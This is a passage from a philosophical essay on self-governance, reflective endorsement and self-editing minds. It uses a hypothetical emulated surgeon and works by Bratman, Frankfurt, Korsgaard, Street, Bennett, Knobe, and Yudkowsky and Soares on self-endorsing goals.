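In his later essays, collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman distinguishes governing oneself at a moment from governing oneself over time. At a moment, a person governs herself when her standpoint is coherent and guides her choice. Over time, she must do this repeatedly, and her choices must also connect as the steps of a plan do.

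He illustrates the difference with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces. The values at stake can't be compared, so neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either. Suppose the young man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times. But by switching, he governs himself less over time than if he had stuck to his first choice.

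Bratman explains the value of these connections by comparing them with the connections between people who act together. When two friends cook a meal together, each intends that they cook it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts their own part to fit the other's. A person who decides in the morning how she will answer an interviewer's questions in the evening is related to herself in a similar way. In the morning she relies on her later intention to carry out the decision, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit her plan. The comparison is only partial, since what she does in the evening can't affect what she did in the morning, and Bratman notes that generations of builders working on one cathedral are a closer match. He rejects the idea that the earlier self makes a bargain with the later one, because the earlier self will not be there to respond if the later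 one breaks it.

The account has to explain willpower. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party. You know that at the party you will think it better to drink more, and that you will regret it afterwards if you do. If you keep the resolution, you act against your judgement at the time, but if you break it, you lose the connection with your earlier plan. Bratman's solution is that planning agents normally also have the end of governing themselves over time. This end can support the morning's resolution enough to change what your standpoint favours at the party, and your judgement about the wine can then change too. Other ends sometimes outweigh the end of self-governance.

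Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a problem for the view that sticking to a resolution is always self-governance. Someone offers you a large reward for deciding now to drink a disgusting toxin later. You will receive the reward before it is time to drink, and keep it whether or not you drink. On this view, you would apparently govern yourself by drinking the toxin even though you would gain nothing from it.

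Bratman avoids this with a condition about regret. A plan typically extends past the action to a time when the person looks back on it, which he calls "plan's end". Someone who kept to one glass would not regret it then, whereas someone who drank the toxin would. She must look back in light of the factual beliefs she had when she chose, so an accident she could not have foreseen does not count against her. Sticking to a plan is therefore part of self-governance over time only if it fits her expected later attitude as well as her earlier decision.

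Mara can be tempted to break her policy in the same way. When a rare tumour comes in, she may feel sure that she is the right surgeon for it, while knowing that she felt equally sure on occasions she later regretted. On Bratman's account, keeping to her policy can then be her own doing, even though the craving has not changed.

### What the ties add to the endorsement check

Satisfaction, in Frankfurt's sense, depends on whether anything in a person resists her present condition. Bratman's account allows a stricter check, in which an edit must also fit the commitments she has held over time. Suppose Mara has had her policy about patients for ten years. Edit A fits it because removing the craving helps her do what she already plans to do.

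Edit C would strengthen Mara's craving and make her content with it. Suppose it also replaced her policy with one of giving recognition great weight. Her attitudes might then agree perfectly, but the new policy would not be a revision of the old one. Bratman's law student may switch from criminal law to tort law because she has learned something new, and her plan to earn the degree continues through the change. Mara would remember adopting her old policy, but none of her own thinking would have led from it to the new one. The old policy's authority to speak for her came from ties across time, so the new one would start without the authority that the old one had gained over ten years, however content she felt.

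Bratman's discussion of Ulysses helps with edits that lock a good policy in place. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Bratman counts this as successful self-management but not self-governance, because the ropes stopped Ulysses from governing himself when the sirens called. Software that stopped Mara's instruments whenever she tried to keep a rare case would resemble the ropes. Edit A would not, since she would still decide about each patient in line with her own standpoint. Even a good policy would be a problem if she could never revise it. Bratman says that if the law student gained conclusive reason to change her field, sticking to the old plan would be stubbornness.

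Bratman doesn't treat every break with an earlier plan as a failure, however. He accepts Sartre's thought that an old project can collapse and a new one rise "on its ruins", and he allows that a person can decisively reject an earlier plan and still govern herself at that moment. A check on self-modification that forbade all such breaks would keep a torturer loyal to his career. If the check allowed them whenever the person was decisive enough, it would approve an edit that simply made the person decisive.

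Editing can also easily defeat the regret condition, because Bratman holds the person's earlier factual beliefs fixed when she looks back but has her judge by her later values. After Edit C, Mara would look back with pleasure. A self-editing mind could even drink Kavka's toxin and then delete its regret, and it would be strange if the deletion made drinking the toxin self-governance. We could instead ask what Mara would have regretted without the edit, but that makes the earlier Mara the judge again.

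An editor could also fake the ties between Mara's earlier and current policies. If the edit gave her a false memory of adopting the new policy years ago, she would think she was following through on an old decision. On Bratman's account this would be a mistake, because the earlier intention never existed, but she couldn't discover the mistake by reflecting. An edit could even remove her aim of governing herself over time, and with it her concern for continuity. She might then still govern herself from moment to moment but see no point in sticking to her earlier plans. A slow change might not need faked ties at all, if each small revision of a policy followed on from the one before.

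### Whether there is reason to keep the ties

Some critics doubt that consistency and coherence matter in themselves. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny argue that norms of coherence are a myth, and Kolodny calls concern for coherence in itself a concern for "psychic tidiness". Bratman agrees that tidiness alone would not matter. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* he argues that there is normally a reason to meet these norms because doing so is part of governing oneself. Levy (2014), in *Normativity and self-relations*, criticises this attempt to derive a reason for coherence from a person's relation to herself. Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, grants Bratman's argument about self-governance at a single moment but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can support the same kind of argument.

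Another worry is that Bratman's view lets people create reasons out of nothing, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Kieran Setiya raises it using intentions that a person can't change. If she can't give up a foolish aim, she can be coherent only by taking the means to it, so a reason to be coherent seems to become a reason to take those means. Bratman denies that his view has this result, and in his 2021 replies to critics, *Planning, time, and self-governance*, he defends his appeal to the end of governing oneself over time against a similar charge. Unchangeable intentions are rare among humans, but a mind that can edit itself could create one at will. If installing a policy were enough to give Mara a reason to follow it, anyone who could edit her could give her reasons. Bratman's best defence is probably that a person who can't reconsider an aim is not governing herself with respect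 to it, but this does not cover an installed policy that she can still revise.

Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, distinguishes governing *from* the self, which means acting from the commitments one already has, from governing the self, which means deciding what those commitments will be. She surveys Bratman's theory along with many others and concludes that none of them explains how a person can govern the self. This gap seldom matters for most people, because their deepest commitments change slowly and mostly without their choosing, but Mara has to choose. If she decides by her current policies, she governs from the self she has, and those policies may be what she ought to change. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on *Rational and Social Agency*, Christine Korsgaard objects that the planning theory is not normative enough. Bratman's account can show that a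 policy belongs to Mara's continuing life, but she may still need to know whether she should keep it.

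## Reflective endorsement as a test of one's own attitudes

Mara can ask whether she should keep any policy, wish or craving, and the natural way to find out is to think it over and see whether she still approves of it. People often treat approving of an attitude on reflection as the same as wanting to have it, or judging it a good one to have. But the result of an endorsement check could depend on which of the three it uses.

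### Wanting, judging and still approving

Frankfurt's physician wants to feel his addicted patients' craving only to become a better doctor, and doesn't think the craving itself is good. Someone can also think it would be better to have an attitude, yet not want it. A woman may judge that it would be better to care about strangers as much as she cares about her neighbours, but be glad that she doesn't, because the change would cost her most of her salary.

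A person reflectively endorses a wish or judgement if they still approve of it after examining it and learning where it came from. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, uses the example of the satirist Bernard Mandeville's claim that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She allows that this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices began, but objects that people who believed it would stop feeling bound by those practices.

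Suppose Mara learned that her teachers had praised modesty because modest surgeons accept lower pay. That evening she would still wish to be rid of her craving, and she might still judge it bad. Whether she endorsed the wish on reflection would depend on how she responded to the discovery. She might decide that she had been manipulated into the wish and drop it, or she might find that her patients were reason enough to keep it.

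### Hume's test

Korsgaard finds an exact version of the test in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume argued that nobody can find the vice in a murder by examining the act. People find their own disapproval instead. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether moral feelings are true, but people can still ask whether they have reason to be glad of these feelings and to let them govern their conduct.

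Korsgaard calls a mental operation that produces judgements a "faculty", and calls its judgements "verdicts". The understanding produces beliefs, and the moral sense produces approval and disapproval. She attributes to Hume the theory that a faculty's verdicts have authority if the faculty gives a favourable verdict on itself. Hume thought the understanding fails this test, because someone who reasons about how reliable her reasoning is becomes less confident the longer she continues. The moral sense passes, because people who learn that it grows out of sympathy approve of sympathy, and so trust their moral feelings more.

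Korsgaard thinks Hume got the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who was answering an objection. We approve of having a moral sense that favours benevolence and would deplore one that favoured malice, but this judgement seems trivial if it comes from our own benevolent moral sense. Hutcheson replied that a person has to judge a moral sense from some standpoint, and that only a few are available: the moral sense itself, goodwill towards others, and self-interest. Nobody can abandon all of these and still ask meaningfully whether something is good.

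Even given this reply, people with a malicious moral sense could pass Hume's test too. They would approve of their moral sense because it encourages malice. Most desires pass when the desire itself sets the standard, since wanting something usually makes a person more likely to get it. The insomniac's desire for sleep is an exception, because it keeps her awake. If recognition were all that mattered, Mara would do well to keep her craving for it, since a surgeon who craves recognition will probably get more of it than one who doesn't care.

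Reflective endorsement is a demanding test only for someone who can judge an attitude from several standpoints. Hume relies on this in his later work when he argues that being virtuous is also in a person's self-interest, partly because it makes her agreeable to herself and to others. Korsgaard concludes that, if he is right, no intelligible challenge to morality remains, because morality has passed the test from every standpoint human beings have.

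Mara's craving currently fails this wider test because it leads her to put patients second. Edit C would make her content with the craving but leave her concern for patients unchanged. If she then reviewed the craving with only her patients in mind, she could still see that it sometimes sends a rare case to the wrong surgeon. To make the craving pass from every standpoint, an editor would also have to weaken that concern. This would take more work, but someone with access to all of Mara's data could do it.

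Hume's defence of morality also depends on a trait that editing could remove, our susceptibility to other people's opinions. He considers a "sensible knave" who cheats only when it does no damage to the general system of justice. As Korsgaard reads him, Hume replies that the knave will come to despise himself, because other people's feelings about us are contagious and he can't help seeing himself as they would if they knew. An emulated knave could edit out this susceptibility, which would leave him with less self-interested reason to be honest. Self-interest would also give him a reason to make the edit.

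### The lawyer who would cure herself

Korsgaard thinks there is a problem even if the knave can't escape his shame. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could easily suppress it. She knows from Hume's theory that she disapproves of injustice because unjust acts usually weaken a system everyone needs, but this one would stay secret and do only good. She concludes that her disapproval has no basis in this case, and Korsgaard remarks that the lawyer would cure herself of the feeling if she could.

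An emulated lawyer could delete a feeling that discourages her from destroying a will. The endorsement check would allow it, since she has traced the feeling to its source and found that the source doesn't support it in this case. But she may have missed that the feeling is general. If she deleted it, she would also lack it the next time she was tempted to destroy a will, when she might be wrong to think that nobody would suffer.

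Korsgaard objects that the lawyer stops reflecting too early. The lawyer asks whether her disapproval is really a reason to act and decides that it isn't. She then feels inclined to do what is useful, but doesn't ask the same question about that inclination. If a disposition needs endorsement before it has authority, so does each motive that comes from it. Korsgaard takes this to be Kant's view of moral thinking, in which people test each motive as they deliberate.

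### Practical identity

Korsgaard's version of the test starts from a difference between humans and other animals. An animal's desire simply moves it, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. While she is asking, the desire can't settle the question, so she needs a reason. For Korsgaard, "reason" refers to success in reflection, so a desire gives the person a reason if she endorses it after stepping back.

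To find out whether she can endorse a desire, Mara states the principle she would be acting on and asks whether she could will it as a law. Korsgaard borrows an example from Plato. Someone might keep his own weapon because he wants it, refuse to return yours because he wants it, or refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second principle is bad. It has the same purpose as the first and the same action as the third, so the fault must lie in how it combines the two. Mara could use the same method when deciding whether to take on a difficult operation. "I will take this case because I am the surgeon most likely to save him" and "I will take this case because people will admire me" describe the same action, but only the first could serve as a law for surgeons.

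The phrase "for surgeons" matters because what a person can will as a law depends on how she sees herself. Korsgaard calls this her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Most people have several, such as friend, parent or member of a profession. Each gives her reasons, and her obligations come from what it forbids. Someone who thinks of herself only as the steward of her own interests will accept any law that serves them over a lifetime, and will be an egoist. Someone who thinks of herself as one rational being among others will accept only laws that all of them could live by together, and Korsgaard reserves the name "moral law" for the requirement to act on those. She grants that her account so far contains an element of relativism.

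Edit B was supposed to leave Mara, like Frankfurt's wanton, with no view about whether her craving should move her, but Korsgaard denies that a reflective person can be like this. Someone who always acts on her strongest desire treats that desire as a reason, and her commitment to doing so is itself a second-order volition. If Korsgaard is right, Mara could not remain without a view after Edit B, because the next time she stepped back from her craving she would have to decide whether to act on it. An editor could prevent that only by damaging her ability to step back.

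To escape the relativism, Korsgaard argues that one identity is not optional. Mara might stop thinking of herself as a surgeon, whether through retirement or an edit, but she would still need some conception of herself to have any reasons. She needs one because she is a reflective being, and this is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. All her reasons depend on her humanity, so if she treats anything as a reason, she must value her humanity too. Korsgaard admits that consistency would not then force Mara to value anyone else's humanity, so she also argues that reasons are as public as the meanings of words. If I call out your name, you have a reason to stop, and if you hurry on, you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse.

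If this argument works, it limits what any reflective mind could endorse, whatever its other attitudes and however it acquired them. That limit would be a very strong safeguard for a mind that can edit itself. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, doubts that the argument works, because he thinks Korsgaard can't adequately justify the critical resources people use to choose among their practical identities. Without that justification, he argues, the laws people give themselves become arbitrary.

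### What a better-informed person would endorse

People reflect briefly and without knowing everything relevant, so some philosophers ask what a person would approve of under better conditions. David Lewis took this approach in his 1989 paper *Dispositional Theories of Value*, which defines values as whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He noted that this definition raises further questions, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

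Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. He means desiring to want it for its own sake, so Frankfurt's physician would not count as valuing the drug. Lewis's ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Mara may know from the hospital's figures that some patients do worse when she keeps their cases, but never have pictured one of them waking up after the operation. Full acquaintance would include imagining that patient, as well as the pleasure of being admired and the people who come to her for treatment only because they have heard of her.

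Lewis's definition depends on a person's dispositions, which an editor can also change. Edit C would change how Mara responded to true information without giving her any false information, and picturing the facts more vividly would not restore her old responses.

Another difficulty is that the order in which people learn things can affect which attitudes they endorse. Suppose Mara reads the life of a vain surgeon who invented an operation that saved thousands of people, and then spends a month with patients whom ambitious surgeons have harmed. She may come to think that surgeons' ambition does enough good to justify the harm to these patients. If she met the patients first, she might find the biography repellent, even though she would end up knowing the same facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, describe a similar effect of timing in *Reflection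 and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They know several people who trace their adult outlook to one thought on one day in early childhood, and who doubt that the same thought on another day would have had the same effect.

The result of reflection also depends on what a person cares about at the start. Two people who care about different things can learn the same facts in the same order and still disagree, because facts alone don't determine what to want. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of improved reflection counts, and each way of deciding has a drawback.

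- If Mara's present attitudes decide, nothing checks those attitudes, and they may conflict about how to reflect as much as they do about her craving.
- If the attitudes she would have after reflecting decide, the answer is circular. A process that brainwashed her could also leave her grateful for it, so almost any process would approve of itself.
- If some neutral standard decides, someone has to say what it is. Many people trust what they think in a calm mood more than what they think in a passionate one, but that preference is already a judgement about how to live.

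The emulated Mara could run some of these experiments with copies of herself that learned the same things in different orders. The copies might disagree about how much ambition a surgeon should have, but it would be surprising if many of them approved of her taking cases she was likely to botch. Idealised reflection can therefore give her good grounds for refusing some edits, even if it doesn't identify one set of attitudes as best.

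### The Mafioso

In his commentary on Korsgaard's lectures, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen describes someone with terrible standards who seems to pass her test. Cohen's idealised Mafioso doesn't believe in keeping promises for their own sake or in relieving suffering because it is suffering. He lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself and thinks that he could not live with himself if he failed, as a decent person facing a hard duty might. By Korsgaard's account, his practical identity forbids him to back out, so he appears to have an obligation to do the hideous thing.

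Replying to her commentators in the 1996 edition of the lectures, Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, because on her view endorsement is what makes an obligation binding. But she argued that reflection has a rule of its own, which is to continue until no further question remains. The Mafioso has asked what his code requires but not whether he should live by it. If he had, he would have come to see the value of humanity and given up his role, so his obligation to be a good person is deeper than his obligation to the code. *Deep Reflection* defends her similarly, tracing immoral action to inadequate reflection. It also rejects David Velleman's reading of her view as concessive, on the grounds that he mixes in his own theory of agency.

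Korsgaard's reply depends on the argument about humanity, since without it the Mafioso could keep asking questions and never arrive at morality. Even if that argument succeeds, her reply makes the test hard to use. The Mafioso believes he has finished reflecting, just as Mara might. If only complete reflection counts, neither can tell from feeling finished whether they have passed.

Cohen also questioned Korsgaard's claim that obligations guard against a loss of identity. According to Matthew Wang Downing, Cohen held that a person may do something he considers wrong and find it typical of himself. Mara disapproves of keeping rare cases for herself, but her colleagues would say that it's just like her. If identity includes such habits, Edit A would remove part of Mara's identity too, and a threat to her identity would not show that she ought to refuse an edit.

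### The giant cheesecakes

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an artificial mind that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall and would not improve by reflecting for longer. When it considers this goal, it sees that having it leads to giant cheesecakes, which are what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a goal "self-endorsing". The mind uses its current preferences to choose its future ones, so it has no reason to give up the goal.

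Yudkowsky and Soares contrast strange goals with errors of belief. A mind that kept making bad predictions about biology experiments would want to correct the fault, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But it would not see a strange goal as a fault. An onlooker might wonder why such an intelligent mind can't reason its way out of an obviously silly preference. They imagine the mind asking in reply why people can't break free of loving their families.

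Yudkowsky and Soares also expect reflection to destroy some attitudes that people treasure. Curiosity, for example, leads a mind to gather information that may prove useful. A mind that had this impulse but no fondness for it might decide that it could now calculate the value of information directly, and delete the impulse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it wasn't inevitable that people would value curiosity for its own sake. An emulated person should take this seriously, because she could make the same deletion and might, in a practical mood, see nothing wrong with it.

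Korsgaard disagrees about what reflection involves. She argues that scientists from another planet would share our basic concepts of the right and the good, because they must have asked what they ought to believe and decided that the question was worth pursuing. They would face problems like ours, even if their solutions differed. If Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake mind asked whether its desire was really a reason to act, her argument about humanity would apply to it. But it has no need to ask that, and asks only whether keeping the goal will produce more cheesecakes.

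The two positions conflict only if a mind could be that capable without ever asking Korsgaard's question. The cheesecake mind suggests that it could, but a thought experiment can't establish this. Mara's case is simpler because she starts out as a human who asks the question, and she would stop only if someone edited the ability out of her. On Korsgaard's view, she has a strong reason to refuse such an edit, since all her other reasons depend on that ability.

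### Coherence and goodness

When a person's attitude passes the test, she learns that it agrees with her other standards, as far as she has examined them. The test could also show Mara that she holds a wish only because of a false belief, or that her craving conflicts with something she cares about more. It can't show that her standards are good. A humane surgeon and Cohen's Mafioso could both pass, and unless Korsgaard's argument about humanity succeeds, the test won't distinguish them.

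A moral realist, who believes in values that hold whatever anyone thinks, would say there is a further fact about whose standards are right. Korsgaard objects that realists infer that such facts exist from their confidence that their beliefs and desires are justified, rather than discovering the facts. If so, they are also relying on reflection.

The philosopher Sharon Street holds that a consideration is a reason for a person if that person's judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. This is a form of constructivism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on her own evaluative standpoint. *The Primacy of the Passions* takes a related position, arguing that people do not perceive value as they perceive the physical world, and that value consists in the order that reflection imposes on desire. Unlike Korsgaard,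 Street denies that scrutiny must lead everyone to morality. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted above all to torture people for fun would have reason to do so. But she argues that such a creature would be far stranger than a one-line description suggests, and very unlike any human being.

Street's answer is stronger than the example of Caligula may suggest. If she is right, no standard is independent of every standpoint, so it is not a flaw in the test that it shows only agreement with one's own standards. On Street's view, even if the Mafioso has reasons to hurt people, Mara's standards give her reasons to stop him. Mara can also reject Edit C outright because it conflicts with what she cares about most, and she doesn't need anyone else's permission to treat that conflict as decisive.

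Constructivism is less helpful when a mind can edit its own standards. Mara could bring her craving and her standards into agreement by deleting the craving, or by weakening every standard that counts against it. Either way, her attitudes would be coherent and she would approve of herself on reflection. If coherence were all she wanted, she would have no reason to prefer either change.

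## Conflict between levels and the choice of which to edit

Edit A, which deletes Mara's craving, and Edit B, which deletes her wish to be rid of it, would both end her conflict, so she can't choose between them by asking which would make her attitudes agree. They differ on Frankfurt's test of free will, which is whether a person has the will she wants. Mara would pass after Edit A. After Edit B she could not pass because, like Frankfurt's wanton, she would have no preference about what moved her. But an editor could also make her content with the craving, as Edit C does, and she would then pass.

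The endorsement check also treats the two edits differently, because it depends on Mara's wish and not on her craving. A reversed check, which required support from the first-order desire instead, would allow Edit B, refuse Edit A, and end the conflict just as well. Nobody recommends this rule, presumably because people expect someone's considered opinion of a craving to be wiser than the craving. That is often true, and probably true of Mara, but it depends on the content of the two attitudes rather than their levels.

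### What the editing tool favours

An editing tool spares a drinker the daily effort of acting on her wish to stop, but it doesn't help her make that wish stronger than her craving in the first place. Suppose she only had to press a button to install the edit. Suber argues that she would not press it if her craving were stronger than her wish to stop.

Suber calls a mind "reform-minded" if its second-order desires are stronger than the first-order desires they conflict with, and "reform-averse" if they are weaker. A reform-minded machine would use the tool to control or purge the desires it disapproved of. A reform-averse machine might ignore the tool, or use it to strengthen the first-order desire. Even a weak second-order desire can cause guilt, shame or hesitation, so the machine might delete the second-order desire to escape those feelings. If Mara were reform-averse, she would make Edit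 B. Suber thinks a machine that did this would make itself less free, because its deliberation would have less effect on what it did. But he also thinks whether a machine is reform-minded is as much a matter of chance as it is for human beings.

Suber's argument about the button is too hasty, though, because wanting a drink doesn't mean wanting to go on wanting drinks. Someone who is sure to choose the whisky at eight in the evening may still press the button at eight in the morning, when she would give up nothing she wants at that moment. Reform is hard for people because they have to refuse the drink every evening, whereas an edit takes one decision, which they can make when the craving is weak. Mara's craving makes her keep the rare cases, but it gives her little interest in the tool until she notices that her guilt is spoiling her enjoyment. So the tool probably gives her wish a slight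 advantage, because the wish is about the craving, which is about something else.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that Mara's wish is stronger than her craving on a random 30% of days, and her craving is stronger on the other 70%. Whenever the wish is stronger, she makes Edit A. When the craving is stronger, she usually enjoys the attention, but on a tenth of those days her guilt annoys her enough that she makes Edit B. Either edit prevents the other, because it removes the desire that would have led her to make it.

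Until she makes an edit, each day has three possible outcomes:

- she makes Edit A, with probability 0.30;
- she makes Edit B, with probability 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07;
- she makes neither, with probability 0.63, and faces the same odds the next day.

The probability that Edit A comes first is the chance that she makes it on day one, plus the chance that she makes it on day two after doing nothing on day one, and so on:

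0.30 + (0.63 × 0.30) + (0.63² × 0.30) + … = 0.30 / (1 − 0.63) = 0.30 / 0.37 ≈ 0.81

Mara would lose her craving about 81% of the time and her wish about 19%, even though the craving is stronger on most days. If she made Edit B whenever the craving was stronger, she would lose the craving only 30% of the time. If she made it on three in seven of those days, the two edits would be equally likely. The result depends on how often each desire is stronger and how readily each leads her to use the tool.

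It also comes quickly. On average she would make one of the edits in under three days, and the chance that she would go ten days without making either is less than 1%. Without the tool she would have wavered for years and a bad week would have done no lasting harm, but with it the first day she acts decides all the later ones. Real moods also come in runs. She might have a fortnight of remorse after a patient's death, or a fortnight of vanity after winning a prize, and whichever came first after she got the tool would probably decide which edit she made.

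### Huckleberry Finn

The higher-level attitude can be the bad one, as it is for Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Frankfurt's addicts make this easy to overlook, since few people want to side with a craving for drugs. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) used Twain's novel to study conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality, by which he means principles that someone sincerely accepts but that Bennett deeply disapproves of.

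Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape down the Mississippi on a raft. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Jim then horrifies him by saying that if he can't buy his children out of slavery, he will arrange to steal them. Huck resolves to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather". But as he leaves, Jim calls him the best friend he ever had, and Huck's resolve weakens. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth, can't, and says Jim is white. He believes he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

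Bennett points out that Huck can give several arguments for turning Jim in but none against it, only the sick feeling that Jim's words give him. It never occurs to Huck that slavery might be wrong, or that he can't be stealing Jim if nobody can own a person.

Bennett writes about principles and feelings rather than orders of desire, but Huck's principles work as an endorsing attitude. Huck condemns his sympathy for Jim and wants to be moved by his duty to Miss Watson instead. If he had been able to edit his own desires, he would surely have deleted the sympathy. The endorsement check would have allowed the edit, and Huck would not have been troubled when the slave-hunters caught Jim.

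A defender of the check could reply that Huck hadn't reflected properly. Bennett agrees that Huck can't or won't think abstractly, and a more thoughtful boy might have rejected the principle that people can be property. But Huck's sympathy is his best evidence that something is wrong with that principle. Bennett describes how a moral principle can become untenable when someone sees what it leads to and can't bear the pity or revulsion they feel. If Huck had deleted his sympathy first, he would have had much less evidence to draw on in any further reflection.

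Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used Huck in a 1999 paper to argue that people can deserve praise for acting against their own better judgement. They held that praise depends on how deeply a motive is rooted in a person and how well it fits with the rest of her, not on whether she approves of it. Huck's kindness to Jim is deeply rooted, so on this view deleting it would remove more of Huck than deleting the principle he learned in Missouri.

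The higher level is not clearly the one Huck should edit. Back on the raft, he reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so there is no use in learning to do right, and he decides to do whatever "come handiest at the time". Later in the book he says that if he had a dog with no more sense than a person's conscience, he would poison it. If he had had the tool at that moment, he might have deleted his conscience. Since Huck's morality is cruel and his sympathies are kind, Bennett expects good results from Huck's decision to stop living by principles. But he thinks principles are worth having, because they guide people when they are angry, depressed or selfish and their sympathies fail them. Within a few hours Huck had a motive for each edit, and whichever he made first would have removed his motive for the other.

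### Which side people call the true self

Mara might try to choose by asking which side of the conflict is really her. People often talk this way about others. The philosopher Joshua Knobe wrote about Mark Pierpont, a devoted member of the "ex-gay" movement whose religious convictions opposed his attraction to men. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's suggestion that people will disagree about which side is the real Pierpont depending on whether they think a gay life is valuable.

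Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this kind of claim in a series of experiments. In the first, 130 people read short descriptions of someone who had changed. Four of the changes were morally good, four were bad, and four were neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. The good and bad changes were opposites, so some participants read about a man who became a better father and others about one who became a worse father. They then said whether the change came from the man's "true self" (the deepest and most essential part of him), his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or other people), or neither. They also rated how far he was now being true to himself. Participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones.

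The second study asked 201 people about eight personal changes that divide American liberals and conservatives. In four, the person moved in a conservative direction, for example from atheism to religion. In the other four, the person moved in a liberal direction, for example from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated how far something deep within the person had always been calling them to change, and they gave higher ratings to changes that matched their own politics. The effect was small, with this match accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain.

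Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes and 2.14 of the four bad ones to the true self. The moral effect accounted for 20% of the variation, about half the original 39%. The political effect accounted for 35%, much more than before.

| Participants | Average rating of liberal changes | Average rating of conservative changes |
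|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

These ratings are on a nine-point scale, and a higher number means that participants saw more of the true self in the change.

Both studies asked about people who had changed, rather than people who felt conflicted. Researchers have also asked participants about a man who was attracted to men but believed that homosexuality was wrong, and participants' own moral views again affected their answers. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that the same way of thinking about the true self explains four oddities in moral judgement, including one about when people call someone weak-willed. That way of thinking might explain why few readers of Twain's novel think Huck was weak, though he was sure he was.

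Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, applies this research to Frankfurt's cases. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel the craving is not part of her true self. Suppose instead that Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. Her second-order desire is then against the aversion, but people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self. Knobe concludes that people side with whichever attitude they think is good.

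To separate the two influences, he describes a student who longs to study one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another, and nobody has a view about which subject is better. He says most people see the longing as her true self, the opposite of what we would expect from Frankfurt's account. He gives no figures for this case, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Frankfurt could answer that he was asking how a person takes a stand on her own desires, not how people use the phrase "true self". The unwilling addict takes a stand whatever onlookers think of him. That is fair, but it means Frankfurt can't rely on our strong feeling that the craving is alien to the addict, because that feeling may come from our view of drugs. It also means Mara can't settle her problem by asking which attitude is the real her. A colleague who thinks ambition ruins surgeons will say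 the wish is the real Mara, and one who thinks it makes them great will say the craving is. Mara would probably judge the same way, so she would be using her opinion of the craving to decide whether that opinion should count.

The Dish also quotes the writer Noah Millman, who would bet that for Pierpont the real self is "the one in conflict". If he is right, Pierpont would lose something whichever side won.

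### Ambivalence as a disease

Frankfurt would reject Millman's suggestion as a model for living. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* quotes him calling ambivalence "a disease of the will" and saying that a healthy will is unified and wholehearted. By ambivalence he means a division among the desires a person identifies with, so that she is on both sides and there is no settled answer about what she really wants.

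Mara isn't ambivalent in this sense, because she sides against her craving. Frankfurt says a person can be wholehearted without either of the opposing impulses disappearing or changing in strength, so he can call her wholehearted without any edit. She would become ambivalent if she also wanted to keep the craving, perhaps because she came to think that ambition had got her through twenty years of training and still made her practise harder than anyone else. She would then have second-order desires both for and against it.

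Only some conflicts of this kind are serious. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, explains that Frankfurt separates conflicts that a person can settle by putting her desires in order from those she can't. Someone who wants to see a film and also to play football can do one today and the other tomorrow. Scheduling wouldn't help in Frankfurt's example of the harder kind, the Rat Man, a patient of Sigmund Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt thinks such a person doesn't know what he wants, and so can't pursue his goals effectively.

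David Velleman argued instead that the Rat Man became ill because he tried to shut out his hatred of his father, and that he would have done better to accept that he both loved and hated him. Many people love and resent their parents without becoming ill. If Velleman is right, an editor that deleted the Rat Man's hatred would be a more efficient version of the strategy that harmed him. It might not harm him in the same way, since the hatred would be gone rather than repressed, but he would also lose any part of the hatred that was a response to how his father had treated him.

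Feldman and Hazlett think that ambivalence is often good for people. Their main example is John, who grew up in an Inuit community and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he came to care just as deeply about animals. When he goes home in the hunting season he wants to join the hunt and wants not to, and he doesn't side with either desire. They give three reasons why he might be worse off if he became wholehearted:

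- He would go on feeling the rejected desire, which would now seem alien to him, and that might hurt more than being torn.
- He would betray something he values. He thinks that the hunters miss the importance of the animals and that his fellow activists miss the importance of the tradition.
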